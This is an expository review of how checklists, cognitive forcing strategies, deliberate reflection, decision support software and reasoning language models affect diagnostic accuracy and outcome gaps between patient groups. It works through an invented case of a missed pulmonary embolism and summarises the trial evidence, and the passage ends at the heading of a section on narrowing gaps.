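# Structured reasoning aids and unequal outcomes in clinical AI decision support

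## Diagnostic error, unequal care and the aids meant to reduce them

Structured reasoning aids are tools and procedures that make a decision-maker go through set steps before deciding. In medicine they include checklists, forced pauses, guided reflection and software prompts, and they are usually meant to reduce diagnostic error. Language models that write out intermediate steps before answering are a recent addition. Many people hope these aids will make diagnosis both more accurate and less unequal between groups of patients. The two effects need separate evidence, because an aid can improve average accuracy while inequality stays the same or grows.

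The standard definition of diagnostic error comes from a 2015 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. As Yen, Epling and colleagues recount in *Toward Safer Diagnoses* (2026), it covers any failure to establish an accurate and timely explanation of a patient's health problem, or to communicate that explanation to the patient. A correct diagnosis therefore counts as an error if it arrives a week late or the patient never hears about it. Researchers who search medical records for diagnostic errors mostly use a narrower definition: a missed opportunity to make a correct and timely diagnosis.

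Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, used the narrower definition in five Swiss hospitals. Two internists reviewed the records of 347 adults on general medical wards and found at least one diagnostic error in 52 of them, or 15% (95% confidence interval 11.6% to 19.1%). The errors harmed 43 of the 52. Earlier studies had put the rate between 5% and 23% of inpatients, and part of that spread surely comes from how hard errors are to recognise. The two reviewers, reading independently, both marked an error in only 18 patients. The team identified most of the other cases by discussing the 48 records on which the reviewers had disagreed.

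The most common failure in the Swiss cohort was that clinicians considered the correct diagnosis late or not at all (40 of the 52 patients). In half of the patients, they gave too much weight to a competing diagnosis. Structured reasoning aids target these two failures.

### How a diagnosis goes wrong

Most accounts of clinical reasoning start from dual-process theory, which psychologists developed to describe thinking in general. Type 1 thinking, or System 1, is fast, automatic and intuitive: the clinician recognises a pattern from earlier patients. Type 2, or System 2, is slow, deliberate and effortful. UCSF CODEX's *Primer 3*, a 2025 teaching text on diagnostic excellence, illustrates Type 1 with the "doorway diagnosis", made almost on sight, and Type 2 with a written assessment that weighs the data for and against each candidate disease. Clinicians switch between the two all the time,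 but Type 1 usually comes first. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) describes interviews in which emergency physicians formed most of their hypotheses without conscious effort, either before seeing the patient or within the first five minutes.

This section uses an invented patient as its running example. A 46-year-old woman comes to an emergency department breathless, with a tight chest. The triage nurse has written "anxiety, previous panic attacks". Her pulse is 112, her oxygen saturation is 92%, her temperature is normal and her lungs sound clear. She had a knee operation eleven days ago. Her left calf is swollen and tender, but nobody has examined it. She has a pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blood clot in the lungs, but the doctor first suspects a panic attack.

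Three biases get most of the blame for mistakes like this one. Anchoring is relying too heavily on the first piece of information, here the triage note, and adjusting too little as new facts come in. Availability is judging a diagnosis likely because examples come easily to mind, as they might if the doctor has treated two panic attacks this week. Premature closure is accepting a diagnosis before verifying it. Once the doctor has settled on panic, they explain away the low oxygen reading and don't examine the calf.

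Fast thinking can also help patients. Amoretti and Lalumera (2026) point out in *Clarifying the muddle* that matching a patient to a prototype gets a typical case of appendicitis treated quickly and reliably, but that the same shortcut fails when the presentation is atypical. Researchers also dispute how many errors cognitive biases cause. In *Diagnostic reasoning and cognitive error in emergency medicine*, Pelaccia, Sherbino and colleagues (2024) attribute errors mainly to missing knowledge. Whether an aid should slow the clinician down or supply facts therefore depends on which cause its designers think matters more.

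### The aids, applied to one patient

A cognitive forcing strategy requires a clinician to stop and make a specific check before accepting a first impression. *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003) set out the idea for emergency medicine and distinguished universal, generic and specific versions. A specific strategy for this patient might require the doctor to name one dangerous alternative, and the finding that rules it out, before writing "anxiety" for anyone who is short of breath. The doctor names pulmonary embolism and looks for a finding that would exclude it, but there isn't one.

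Such rules depend on the clinician remembering and choosing to apply them. Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede (2013), in *Cognitive debiasing 2*, place them on a scale of "forcing functions" that runs from gentle nudges to absolute constraints. Their example of a constraint is removing concentrated potassium solutions from hospital wards so that nobody there can inject one by mistake. Diagnosis rarely allows anything so firm, because a hospital cannot remove a wrong diagnosis in the way it can remove a drug.

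A process checklist prompts clinicians to examine their own thinking. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes one built on the mnemonic SLOW: are you sure, and why; look at the data for what is lacking; consider the opposite; imagine the worst case. The second prompt might make the doctor here reconsider, because panic does not explain an oxygen saturation of 92%. A diagnostic time-out is a planned pause to reassess the leading diagnosis. *Managing Interruptions to Improve Diagnostic Decision-Making* suggests using the pause to imagine a future in which the current diagnosis has turned out to be wrong. Neither procedure mentions blood clots, so the doctor would have to think of embolism unaided.

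A content checklist, by contrast, lists diagnoses or findings to consider. One for sudden breathlessness would include pulmonary embolism, heart attack, pneumonia, collapsed lung and asthma, including any the doctor had not thought of. Such lists are meant to help because, as *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* explains, the hypotheses that physicians have in mind determine which information they gather and how they interpret it. A diagnosis that they consider late, or never, is therefore hard to recover even when supporting evidence arrives. A checklist does not help doctors think of diseases that it omits.

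Deliberate reflection takes longest. Mamede and Schmidt, in *Deliberate reflection and clinical reasoning*, give the steps. The clinician reads the case and commits to a first diagnosis, then lists the findings that support it, the findings that speak against it, and the findings that ought to be present if it were true but are not. Next comes an alternative diagnosis, with the same three lists, and so on for each further alternative. At the end the clinician ranks the candidates by likelihood and makes a final decision. For the woman in the emergency department the result could look like this:

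| Diagnosis | Findings for | Findings against | Expected but absent | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panic attack | Earlier attacks, tight chest, fast pulse | Oxygen saturation of 92% | A trigger, tingling fingers | 2 |
| Pulmonary embolism | Recent knee operation, fast pulse, low oxygen, swollen and tender calf | No sharp pain on breathing in | Coughing up blood | 1 |
| Pneumonia | Breathlessness, low oxygen | Normal temperature, clear lungs | Cough with phlegm | 3 |

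Much of the aid's value comes from the column of absent findings, which lists what a diagnosis predicts but the notes lack. When the doctor first writes down "pulmonary embolism", a swollen leg belongs in that column, and its absence from the notes is a reason to examine the leg.

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific advice or prompts at the time of a decision. In this case it could take the operation date and pulse from the electronic record and open the Wells score, a standard points scale for pulmonary embolism. The pulse and the recent surgery each earn 1.5 points, for a total of 3. A total above 4 counts as "embolism likely" and normally leads to a scan; a lower total normally leads to a blood test first. Signs of a clot in the leg are worth 3 points, so if somebody examines the calf, the total rises to 6. A further 3 points depend on whether the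 doctor considers embolism at least as likely as any other diagnosis. A clinician convinced that this is panic will not award them, so the first impression lowers the score.

Hartigan and colleagues report that the more effective systems work automatically within the clinician's routine and recommend an action when and where the decision is made. This is the main practical difference between decision support and a forcing strategy that the doctor has to remember to use. The software can appear for every breathless patient, including those the doctor feels no doubt about.

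### What a reasoning model does

A language model generates text in small pieces, each of which depends on all the text before it. If the model has to give a diagnosis straight away, it must do the computation behind that diagnosis before the first word of the answer. If it first writes intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, the answer can depend on those steps too, which gives the model more computation and a place to hold partial results. Anyone can prompt an ordinary model to work step by step, but a reasoning model has been trained further to do so, typically by reinforcement learning. In this training, the model makes many attempts at problems whose answers a program can check, and the kinds of chain that end in correct answers become more probable. One example is DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that became widely known in early 2025. *Medical reasoning in LLMs* compares its output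 on medical cases with theories of human clinical reasoning, including dual-process theory.

A reasoning model given the notes on the breathless woman would probably write something close to the table above. It would list candidate diagnoses, compare the findings with each, note that the low oxygen saturation fits panic badly and end with a ranking. The written result resembles deliberate reflection and has some of the same use, since a colleague can read the steps and object to one.

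Checklists and chains of thought work differently. Someone other than the user fixes a checklist's steps in advance, whereas the model that gives the answer also writes the chain of thought. Nothing compels the chain to contain a particular check unless a developer adds that requirement. The kind of reinforcement learning just described rewards the final answer, so a chain with a poor step in the middle can still receive the full reward. The written steps may also be unfaithful, meaning that they don't reflect what determined the answer. An early error in the chain becomes part of the text that conditions everything after it, which looks a lot like anchoring.

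The information available to the model matters just as much. A doctor halfway through a checklist can go back and examine the patient's calf, while a model that has only the notes can at best recommend that someone do so. Some systems can query records or request tests, which narrows the difference, but they still rely on what other people measured and wrote down.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, compares the typical errors of clinicians and algorithmic systems. Clinicians err through anchoring, availability and premature closure. Algorithmic errors come from dataset bias, shortcuts learned from accidental patterns in the training data, and labels that are poor proxies for what the developers wanted to predict. It is not obvious how longer reasoning could correct a bad label. The errors also differ in scale, because one doctor's prejudice affects that doctor's patients, whereas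 a flaw in a widely used model can recur in every hospital that runs it.

### Fewer errors and smaller gaps

An outcome gap is the difference between patient groups in a rate such as missed diagnosis. Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 patients from each of two groups, and its clinicians miss the diagnosis in 100 patients from Group A and 140 from Group B. The rates are 10% and 14%, so the gap is 4 percentage points, and Group B's rate is 1.4 times Group A's. The hospital then introduces an aid that works, and the table gives four ways it might do so.

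| Effect of the aid | Missed in A | Missed in B | Missed in all | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 100 | 140 | 240 | 4.0 | 1.40 |
| 20% fewer errors in both groups | 80 | 112 | 192 | 3.2 | 1.40 |
| 30 fewer errors in each group | 70 | 110 | 180 | 4.0 | 1.57 |
| 40 fewer in A, 20 fewer in B | 60 | 120 | 180 | 6.0 | 2.00 |
| 10 fewer in A, 50 fewer in B | 90 | 90 | 180 | 0.0 | 1.00 |

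Both groups have fewer missed diagnoses in every case. A proportional cut shrinks the gap from 40 missed diagnoses to 32, but Group B's patients still have 1.4 times Group A's risk. A cut of 30 in each group leaves the gap at 40 and raises the risk ratio to 1.57. When the aid works better for Group A, the gap grows to 60 and the ratio to 2.0, although 20 people in Group B get a diagnosis that clinicians would otherwise have missed.

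The last three rows have the same total. In each case, a hospital that reported only its overall error rate would show a fall of a quarter, from 240 to 180, and readers could not tell whether the gap had closed, held steady or widened by half. Even a large, careful study of accuracy therefore provides no information about equity unless it separates its results by group.

An aid can narrow the gap in errors between two groups while raising the ratio. If Group A starts with 100 errors and Group B with 140, and the aid removes a share r_A of the errors in Group A and r_B in Group B, the gap shrinks only if 140 × r_B is larger than 100 × r_A, so r_B must exceed about 0.71 × r_A. The ratio shrinks only if r_B exceeds r_A. For example, if the aid removes 25% of the errors in Group A and 20% in Group B, the counts fall to 75 and 112. The gap narrows from 40 to 37, but the ratio rises from 1.40 to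 1.49. Someone could truthfully claim that inequality fell or that it rose, depending on the measure, so it is worth asking for each group's error rates. Those rates also show whether a gap closed because Group A's care got worse.

With 1,000 patients in each group, the 95% confidence interval around the original 4-point gap runs from roughly 1.2 to 6.8 points, so a change from 4.0 to 3.2 could not be distinguished from chance. Showing that an aid narrows a gap takes far more patients than showing that the gap exists, which is one reason to expect less evidence about equity than about accuracy.

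### Where a gap comes from

The cause of Group B's 40 extra errors largely determines which row of the table a hospital ends up in. Yen and colleagues divide the contributors to diagnostic error into patient factors (access, health literacy and trust), clinician factors (knowledge and cognitive bias), and the availability and accuracy of tests. When judging reasoning aids, it helps to distinguish four sources of error: biased judgment, missing knowledge about a group, unequal data and testing, and unequal access to care.

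The size of a gap in diagnostic error does not show what caused it. In the Swiss cohort, patients with a neurocognitive or psychiatric disorder had about twice the odds of a diagnostic error. Their doctors may have dismissed physical complaints, but Yen and colleagues also note that depression and psychosis can impair concentration and disorder thinking, which leads to inaccurate symptom histories. Even a doctor with no prejudice would have trouble working from such histories.

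Biased judgment is the source that the invented case illustrates. The words "previous panic attacks" changed how the doctor interpreted a fast pulse. Croskerry and colleagues describe biases that clinicians unconsciously learn from their workplaces towards whole classes of patients, such as people with psychiatric conditions or people whom staff regard as drug seekers. Amoretti and Lalumera mention that mental shortcuts reinforce disparities in diagnosis through stereotyping by race, gender, age and disability. A reasoning aid could plausibly counter this bias, since a forcing strategy or a content checklist puts embolism back among the possible diagnoses whatever the triage note contains.

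Getting clinicians to use a checklist is difficult. Croskerry and colleagues warn that clinicians often don't notice their biases, and that overconfidence is among the strongest obstacles to correcting them. A doctor who feels certain about an anxious woman's diagnosis will see no reason to use the checklist. Aids that start automatically for every patient with a given symptom should work better than aids the clinician chooses to start, because the same bias can affect that choice. Even an automatic aid comes late if bias has already influenced which questions the doctor asked and what went into the notes.

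Errors caused by missing knowledge need a different remedy. Redness over an inflamed leg is harder to see on dark skin, and a doctor who trained on pictures of pale legs may overlook it without being prejudiced against the patient. Asking "What else could this be?" will not help much, because the doctor answers from the same incomplete knowledge. A content checklist or a decision support system can supply the missing fact if its designers knew and included it. If they worked from the typical presentation in Group A, the aid will improve diagnosis mostly in Group A, and the hospital's results will move towards the row with 60 and 120. A language model has a similar limitation because, although it may hold more facts about a neglected group than most doctors do, it learned them from a literature that neglected the group.

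Unequal data and testing affect every aid. Pulse oximeters, the finger clips that measure oxygen saturation, tend to read too high on darker skin. Had the clip shown 96% for this woman instead of 92%, the checklist, the reflection table and the model's prompt would all have lacked the best evidence against a panic attack. Unequal testing has a slower effect. Where clinicians order fewer scans for a group, they confirm fewer embolisms in it, and a model trained on their records learns that the group has fewer embolisms. Recorded diagnoses are then a poor measure of who has the disease, which is the labelling failure on Sánchez's list. The shortage of tests also hides diagnostic errors, so the measured gap between groups can be smaller than the real one. A reasoning aid can prompt a doctor to order the scan or to distrust a reading that doesn't fit, but it cannot recover a measurement that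 nobody took.

Reasoning aids can do little about unequal access to care, because hospitals use them only once a patient is with a clinician. Yen and colleagues describe rural patients without nearby specialists or reliable transport, clinics that lose contact with people who have moved, and long waits for referral. In one study they cite, patients who referred themselves had 3.2 times more delay than those whose primary care doctor referred them. If a breathless woman with a blood clot lives two hours from the nearest scanner and decides to wait until morning, a checklist in the emergency department can't help her while she is at home. How clinicians treat patients can also affect access, however. Patients who have been labelled as drug seekers may stay away for fear of the same treatment, so an aid that made such labels rarer might, over years, bring a few of them back.

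## Experiments on whether structured reasoning makes clinicians more accurate

Structured reasoning aids make clinicians slightly more accurate, on average, in tests on written or simulated cases. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal, Hooftman, Gunput and colleagues, 2022) provides the best overall estimate. It combined 29 controlled experiments involving 2,732 medical students and professionals, and included only tools that could be used while making a diagnosis, excluding those meant for teaching.

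The results that Staal and colleagues first pooled varied too much for one average to mean much. I², which estimates how much of the variation between studies reflects real differences rather than chance, was 70%. It fell to 38% after they removed three studies in which participants had trained with the tool before the measurement. The remaining 26 studies gave an effect of Hedges' g = 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29).

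### What an effect of 0.20 means in diagnoses

Hedges' g is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a small correction for small samples:

g = (average with the aid − average without it) ÷ pooled standard deviation × (1 − 3 ÷ (4N − 9))

N is the total number of participants. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers combine results from a test of six cases with results from a test of fifty, but it obscures how many more diagnoses are correct. Calculating that requires the standard deviation of scores on a real test. In a trial of the SLOW checklist, described below, students and doctors each attempted ten cases, and the published confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 1.5 cases. On that test, a g of 0.20 would mean 0.3 more correct diagnoses per ten cases, or one more in every 33. The ends of the confidence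 interval around that g correspond to one in 67 and one in 23.

The conversion is rough, because the same gain in diagnoses produces a larger g in a group whose scores vary less, but it gives the right order of magnitude. A typical clinician using an aid would score better than about 58% of clinicians without one, compared with 50% if the aid had no effect. Staal and colleagues call the improvement small but clinically important, which seems fair for a hospital that makes thousands of diagnoses a year, provided the benefit carries over from test cases to patients.

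An earlier meta-analysis, *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making* (Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth, 2019), reviewed 44 studies with 4,380 participants and estimated a larger effect for guided reflection, 0.38 (0.23 to 0.52). On the ten-case test, that would be one extra correct diagnosis in about 18 cases. Reflection was the only strategy they could pool, because the studies of workshops, checklists and feedback had too many methodological problems. Even for reflection, Mamede and Schmidt count only 23 studies in the review with sufficient controls. The estimated effect of reflection is about twice that of other aids, but the two confidence intervals overlap, and Staal and colleagues could not identify any factor that led to larger improvements.

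Checklists have a mixed record. Al-Khafaji, Townshend and colleagues (2022), in *Checklists to reduce diagnostic error*, found 14 evaluations that measured diagnostic error or a related outcome. Seven showed an improvement, six did not and one had mixed results. Much of this variation follows study design, as four of the five before-and-after studies reported better accuracy, compared with two of the six randomised trials. Without a separate control group, researchers cannot tell a checklist's effect from that of practice or of looking at the same case again.

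A second look doesn't fully explain the gains from checklists. In one of the two successful randomised trials, people reading electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity) corrected 27% of their errors with a checklist and only 4% without it. In the other, a checklist for reading X-rays with several abnormalities raised the share of abnormalities that clinicians found from 41.9% to 50.1%.

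Al-Khafaji and colleagues also sorted the checklists by content. Those that prescribed actions, such as calculating the heart rate or examining a particular area, reduced errors in five of seven studies. Those meant to guide thinking, which in this classification included lists of possible diagnoses, did so in four of ten. The five successes cover a narrow range of tasks, since four come from Sibbald's checklists for ECGs and heart examinations and the fifth is the X-ray checklist. Reading an ECG suits a checklist unusually well because the steps are known in advance and all the data are on the page. Sceptics cited in the review make a related point about surgery, where checklists have improved safety by making sure that staff carry out specific tasks. A clinician with an undiagnosed patient often doesn't yet know which tasks matter.

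The larger literatures on debiasing mostly concern people other than clinicians, so they cannot replace trials of clinicians making diagnoses. *Debiasing Health-Related Judgments and Decision Making* counts 60 of 87 interventions as at least partly successful, but only 13 of the 87 were aimed at health professionals. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, gathered 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants, all in educational settings.

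### Trials of tools aimed at bias

O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested the four SLOW prompts in a randomised trial. They wrote ten short cases, each meant to trigger a bias such as overconfidence or availability, and put them online for medical students and doctors in Britain, Ireland and North America. Half the volunteers had to complete an on-screen SLOW checklist for each case before moving on, while the rest solved them unaided. Everyone could see a timer counting upwards.

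Participants who used SLOW got 2.8 cases right on average, and those without it got 3.1 (P = 0.49). None of the ten cases showed a significant difference either.

This trial is weaker evidence against the tool than it looks. O'Sullivan and Schofield analysed only 76 of the 300 people who signed up. The rest dropped out or gave unusable answers, and most of them quit after a question or two. (The paper reports 244 exclusions, but 224 fits both the total and the drop-out rate.) The researchers had calculated that they needed about 168 participants for a 90% chance of detecting the benefit they hoped for. A sample that size gives a 90% chance of detecting a standardised effect of about 0.5, two and a half times the average that Staal and colleagues later found. A trial would need roughly 1,050 people to have the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.20. The confidence interval for the difference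 ran from 0.94 fewer correct cases with SLOW to 0.45 more, so it includes a gain of 0.3. The trial makes a large benefit unlikely but provides very little evidence about a small one.

Participants also may not have used the tool as intended. They took 1,472 seconds over the ten cases with SLOW and 1,359 without it, a difference that chance could easily produce (P = 0.37). That is about eleven extra seconds per case for four questions meant to make a doctor reconsider. O'Sullivan and Schofield suspect that some participants just clicked through the questions.

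People who used SLOW in person liked it. The researchers asked 20 students and doctors in Edinburgh to think aloud while solving the cases, and introduced the tool to three-quarters of them. Participants rarely changed their minds after answering, but did so slightly more often with SLOW. One case involved a hidden infection, which some participants immediately took for drug-seeking. Going back to the beginning helped many participants reframe a problem, and considering the opposite led others to make safer plans in case their diagnosis was wrong. Counting correct diagnoses would not measure that last benefit. However, an interview with somebody watching is an unusually favourable setting for the tool, and participants' sense that it helped them is only weak evidence of a real benefit.

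Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014) tested teaching instead of an on-screen tool in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*. They gave 145 final-year medical students a 90-minute seminar on availability bias and search satisficing (stopping the search after finding one diagnosis and so missing a second), and how to counter them. A control group of 46 students had the time for private study. More than three weeks later, both groups worked through six relevant cases in an ordinary end-of-rotation exam.

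When a patient had two conditions, 52% of the trained students and 48% of the controls looked for the second. When a common diagnosis was tempting but wrong, 45% of each group found the correct, uncommon one. Two further cases had only one diagnosis, to test whether training made students see conditions that were not there. In these cases, 64% of the trained students and 77% of the controls named a second condition. None of the differences was significant.

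I think the false alarms are the most informative result, because students in both groups "found" a second diagnosis at least as often when none existed as when one did. They were already looking for more, but they seem to have been unable to tell a real second finding from an imaginary one, and a seminar on bias did not teach them to do this.

Sherbino and colleagues did not randomise their trial. The first eight student groups got the seminar and the next three served as controls. With so few controls, they could reliably detect only a difference of about 20 percentage points or more. They also suggest that novices may already reason slowly and analytically, so a strategy for interrupting intuition would do little for them and might help experts more.

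The seminar's effect may also have worn off, although an earlier pilot offers little support for a strong immediate effect. Oliver, Oliver and Body (2017) summarise the pilot in *Poor evidence on whether teaching cognitive debiasing, or cognitive forcing strategies*. Of the 47 students tested straight after the seminar, 64% looked for a second diagnosis in cases like those they had studied, and 55% did so in cases that were different. Among the nine students tested two weeks later, the figures were 22% and 11%. That group was very small, and the pilot had no control group. Oliver and colleagues searched for trials of such teaching in emergency medicine and found only these two studies, neither of which included qualified doctors.

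### Deliberate reflection

The most favourable results come from experiments on deliberate reflection. Mamede and Schmidt review this work, most of it from their own research programme. In an early experiment, internal medicine residents (doctors in specialist training) diagnosed some cases as fast as they could and others by deliberate reflection. Reflection substantially increased their accuracy on complex cases but made no difference on simple ones.

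A follow-up added medical students. Residents again improved on complex cases (by more than 35%) but not on simple ones. Students did better on simple cases when they reflected than when they answered intuitively, but worse on complex ones. Reflection apparently helps when a case is hard enough to mislead the clinician and the clinician knows enough to notice. A student who doesn't know what distinguishes two diseases can fill in the table and abandon a first guess that happened to be right.

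Other experiments first induced an error and then tried to undo it. In one, residents read a Wikipedia page about Q fever or Legionnaires' disease in the morning and diagnosed cases in the afternoon. Some of the cases resembled the disease they had read about but were something else. They got more of these cases wrong than residents who had not read about the disease. After deliberate reflection, their accuracy returned to the level of those other residents. Reflection also corrected errors caused by "salient distracting features", the term *Why do doctors make mistakes?* (Mamede, van Gog and colleagues, 2014) uses for findings unrelated to the patient's problem that grab attention because they are strongly associated with one disease.

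Warning doctors about wrong suggestions might also make them reject correct ones. *From Classroom to Clinic*, a review of orthopaedic education, describes a study that gave 79 third-year residents written cases with a referral diagnosis attached. Reflection reduced the rate at which residents confirmed misleading referral diagnoses from 25.9% to 17.6%. When the referral was correct, accuracy rose from 49.1% to 62.0%, so the residents were not simply rejecting more suggestions.

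These are good results, but the comparisons make reflection look somewhat better than they should. A group told to answer as fast as possible is a weak comparison, and a doctor in an ordinary consultation is neither racing nor filling in a table. When reflection follows a first answer, participants also get more time and a second reading of the case. In *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, 61 Brazilian students gave a first diagnosis for each of 12 skin images before one group reflected, so both groups at least started from the same point. Mamede and Schmidt report that reflection improved final-year students' diagnosis of skin lesions and fourth-year students' performance in a practical clinical exam.

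Experiments in which people are told to reflect don't show whether they would do so on their own. According to *Teaching medical students to apply deliberate reflection*, students who had learned the procedure reasoned more reflectively on later cases, whether or not they had been told to expect difficulty. The study did not establish whether their diagnoses also became more accurate.

### Lists of diagnoses

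*Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* reports an experiment with an incomplete content checklist. Ninety fourth-year medical students in Berlin each diagnosed six simulated patients with breathlessness on a computer, choosing from 30 tests. One group worked unaided. A second had to write down and rank the diagnoses they considered. A third did the same with a list of 17 possible diagnoses, which contained the right answer for three of the six patients. The researchers told this third group that the answer might be missing.

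| Condition | Right diagnosis among those the student wrote down | Right final diagnosis | Average confidence (10 to 100) | Minutes per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | Not recorded | 49% | 59 | 2:59 |
| Prompt to list and rank | 69% | 53% | 65 | 3:28 |
| Prompt and checklist, answer included | 89% | 75% | 73 | 3:52 |
| Prompt and checklist, answer missing | 66% | 43% | 68 | 4:20 |

The prompt alone made no significant difference to accuracy. Adding a list that included the right answer increased the share of students who wrote down that answer by 20 percentage points and the share who chose it by 22. Nearly all of the list's benefit seems to have come from suggesting the right disease to students who would not otherwise have thought of it. The list did little to improve how students chose between the diseases they were considering.

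When the list lacked the right diagnosis, accuracy was 6 points lower than with no aid, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.60). If we take the figures at face value, a list has to contain the right diagnosis in about one case in five to match the accuracy of no aid (0.19 × 75% + 0.81 × 43% ≈ 49%). A sensible list for breathlessness should do that easily, but clinicians would still be less accurate for patients whose disease the list's designers omitted.

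Both versions of the list raised students' confidence by about 10 points. When the list left out the correct answer, students spent over a minute longer on each case than the unaided group and were more confident but no more accurate. This is a concern because a confident doctor has less reason to ask for a second opinion.

Whether a checklist helps also depends on how difficult the case is. AHRQ describes an experiment in which Shimizu and colleagues gave medical students either a list of possible diagnoses for the case or a general debiasing checklist, which asked, for example, whether they had taken a complete history. On difficult cases, the list of diagnoses improved accuracy and the debiasing checklist did not. On easy cases, using a checklist made students less accurate. Perhaps students who had the right answer at once began to doubt it when they saw a list of alternatives.

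Only one other study in AHRQ's account directly compares content and process checklists. Sibbald and colleagues gave clinicians either a content checklist or a debiasing (process) checklist for reading ECGs. Neither significantly improved performance overall, although the same content checklist had worked in several of their earlier studies. AHRQ concludes from limited evidence that content checklists look more promising than process checklists.

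### Bias or missing knowledge

These trials are relevant to a long dispute about why diagnoses go wrong. Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician, and others trace many errors to cognitive bias. In their view, the doctor could have reached the right answer but missed it by taking a mental shortcut. Sherbino and colleagues note that Croskerry has catalogued 32 such biases and proposed training students early to recognise them. This view is still taught. In *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, a lecture for first-year emergency residents, Ginsburg (2025) attributes medical errors largely to cognition rather than lack of knowledge.

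Geoffrey Norman, who worked on the 2014 trial with Sherbino, takes the other view, that doctors err mostly because they don't know enough about the diseases in question. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* argues strongly that expert physicians have no special mode of reasoning, and that there is therefore no general reasoning skill to teach. On this view, telling doctors to think harder doesn't make up for knowledge they lack.

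Counting biases in past errors has not settled whether clinicians err mainly because of biased processing or because they lack knowledge. A literature review by Monash Health (2020), an Australian health service, found that researchers reported framing effects and overconfidence most often, but that the studies were too weak to estimate accurately how common these biases are. Trials of remedies offer a better test, because the two explanations predict different results. If biased processing is the main problem and clinicians can correct it once alerted, process checklists and forcing strategies should help those who already have the relevant knowledge. If lack of knowledge is the main problem, those aids should do little, and content checklists should help whenever they contain the missing fact.

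Overall, the results favour the knowledge account. SLOW and the forcing seminar produced no measurable gain, the Berlin prompt produced a slight gain at most, and the debiasing checklist failed on both easy and hard cases. The lists of diagnoses helped when they included the correct diagnosis. Reflection made students less accurate on complex cases, which is hard to explain if errors come only from failing to slow down.

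A lack of knowledge alone does not easily explain the Wikipedia experiment. Reading about Legionnaires' disease did not make the residents forget anything, yet they made more errors afterwards, and they recovered by going over the same case again without any new facts. They must have had the knowledge and failed to use it. O'Sullivan and Schofield likewise argue that their cases needed no advanced knowledge, and they found that error rates did not differ by seniority. Their argument is less convincing. All but one of the participants failed the case on base-rate neglect, which means ignoring how common a disease is to begin with, and a person who has never learned to combine a base rate with a test result also lacks knowledge, in this case of statistics.

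The two accounts can both be true, because bias can affect which disease comes to mind first, while knowledge determines whether the doctor notices that it doesn't fit. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* cites an intervention by Mamede and colleagues that taught physicians the features which distinguish similar-looking diseases. Those physicians then resisted bias, so the bias was real, and the remedy was knowledge about diseases rather than about biases. Deliberate reflection may work in a similar way. It looks like a process aid because its instructions contain no medical facts, but every step makes the clinician retrieve facts about a particular disease and compare them with the patient. Mamede and Schmidt regard the mechanism as unclear and tentatively suggest that reflection reorganises prior knowledge.

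I would not conclude that process aids don't work. The trials that failed were too small to rule out a modest benefit, and Staal and colleagues found no significant differences between subgroups in a much larger pool of participants. A single tool may also not work for every bias. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* argues that a pause or an alternative starting point may be enough against anchoring, whereas confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for one's existing view, often requires a deliberate search for contrary evidence. In the SLOW trial, users did a little better than controls on the confirmation-bias case (46% correct against 38%) and worse on a framing case (16% against 32%). Neither difference was significant, but a tool that helps with one bias and hinders with another could show no effect on average.

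### From written cases to patients

Almost all of this evidence comes from vignettes (short written descriptions of a patient) or simulations. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* notes that researchers have studied clinicians' thinking mainly in such settings, and calls for new study designs to test hypotheses in real settings. With vignettes, every participant sees the same patient, the right answer is known, and nobody is harmed, but vignettes leave out much of what makes diagnosis difficult.

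Most importantly, the author of a vignette has already asked the questions, examined the patient and written down the findings that matter. In the invented case of the breathless woman with a blood clot, the decisive step was to examine her calf, and a doctor reading a vignette that mentioned the swelling would not have had to take that step. The Berlin experiment was closer to real practice because students chose their own tests. None of the aids changed how many tests they ordered or how relevant those tests were, so the better diagnoses came from better use of much the same information. An aid that works this way will not help when the key finding is missing from the notes.

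Researchers also tend to choose difficult or misleading cases, since an aid cannot improve on answers that are already right. Ordinary practice has many more easy cases. Consider a hypothetical aid that raises accuracy by 10 points on the hardest tenth of patients and lowers it by 2 points on everyone else. It would look excellent in a trial of hard cases, but in the clinic it would lower overall accuracy by 0.8 points, because the hard cases would add 1 point and the rest would subtract 1.8. Shimizu's results on easy cases show that such a loss is plausible.

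It is hard to say whether vignettes overstate or understate the benefit of the aid. In an experiment the researcher decides whether to use it, but on a ward the doctor usually decides, and an overconfident doctor may never start. Interruptions and tiredness probably make errors more common in practice and checklists harder to finish. But a doctor responsible for a real patient has more reason to take the questions seriously than an anonymous volunteer answering a quiz found on social media.

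Accuracy on test cases is only part of what patients need. A doctor who makes a wrong diagnosis but arranges a follow-up visit may do less harm than one who is right more often but never follows up. Checklists could also lead to unnecessary tests, a drawback that few vignettes capture because ordering a test in them has no consequences.

Al-Khafaji and colleagues include a retrospective study of a checklist for abdominal pain used in practice. Diagnostic accuracy was 94.8% with the checklist and 82% without it in one subgroup, and 95.3% and 86% in another. These gains are much larger than the pooled experiments would suggest, but a retrospective comparison cannot rule out that the doctors who used the checklist, or their patients, differed in other ways.

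In the Berlin experiment, the same male actor played all six patients, so the results cannot show whether the list would help some groups of patients more than others.

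## Experiments on whether structured reasoning narrows gaps between patient groups

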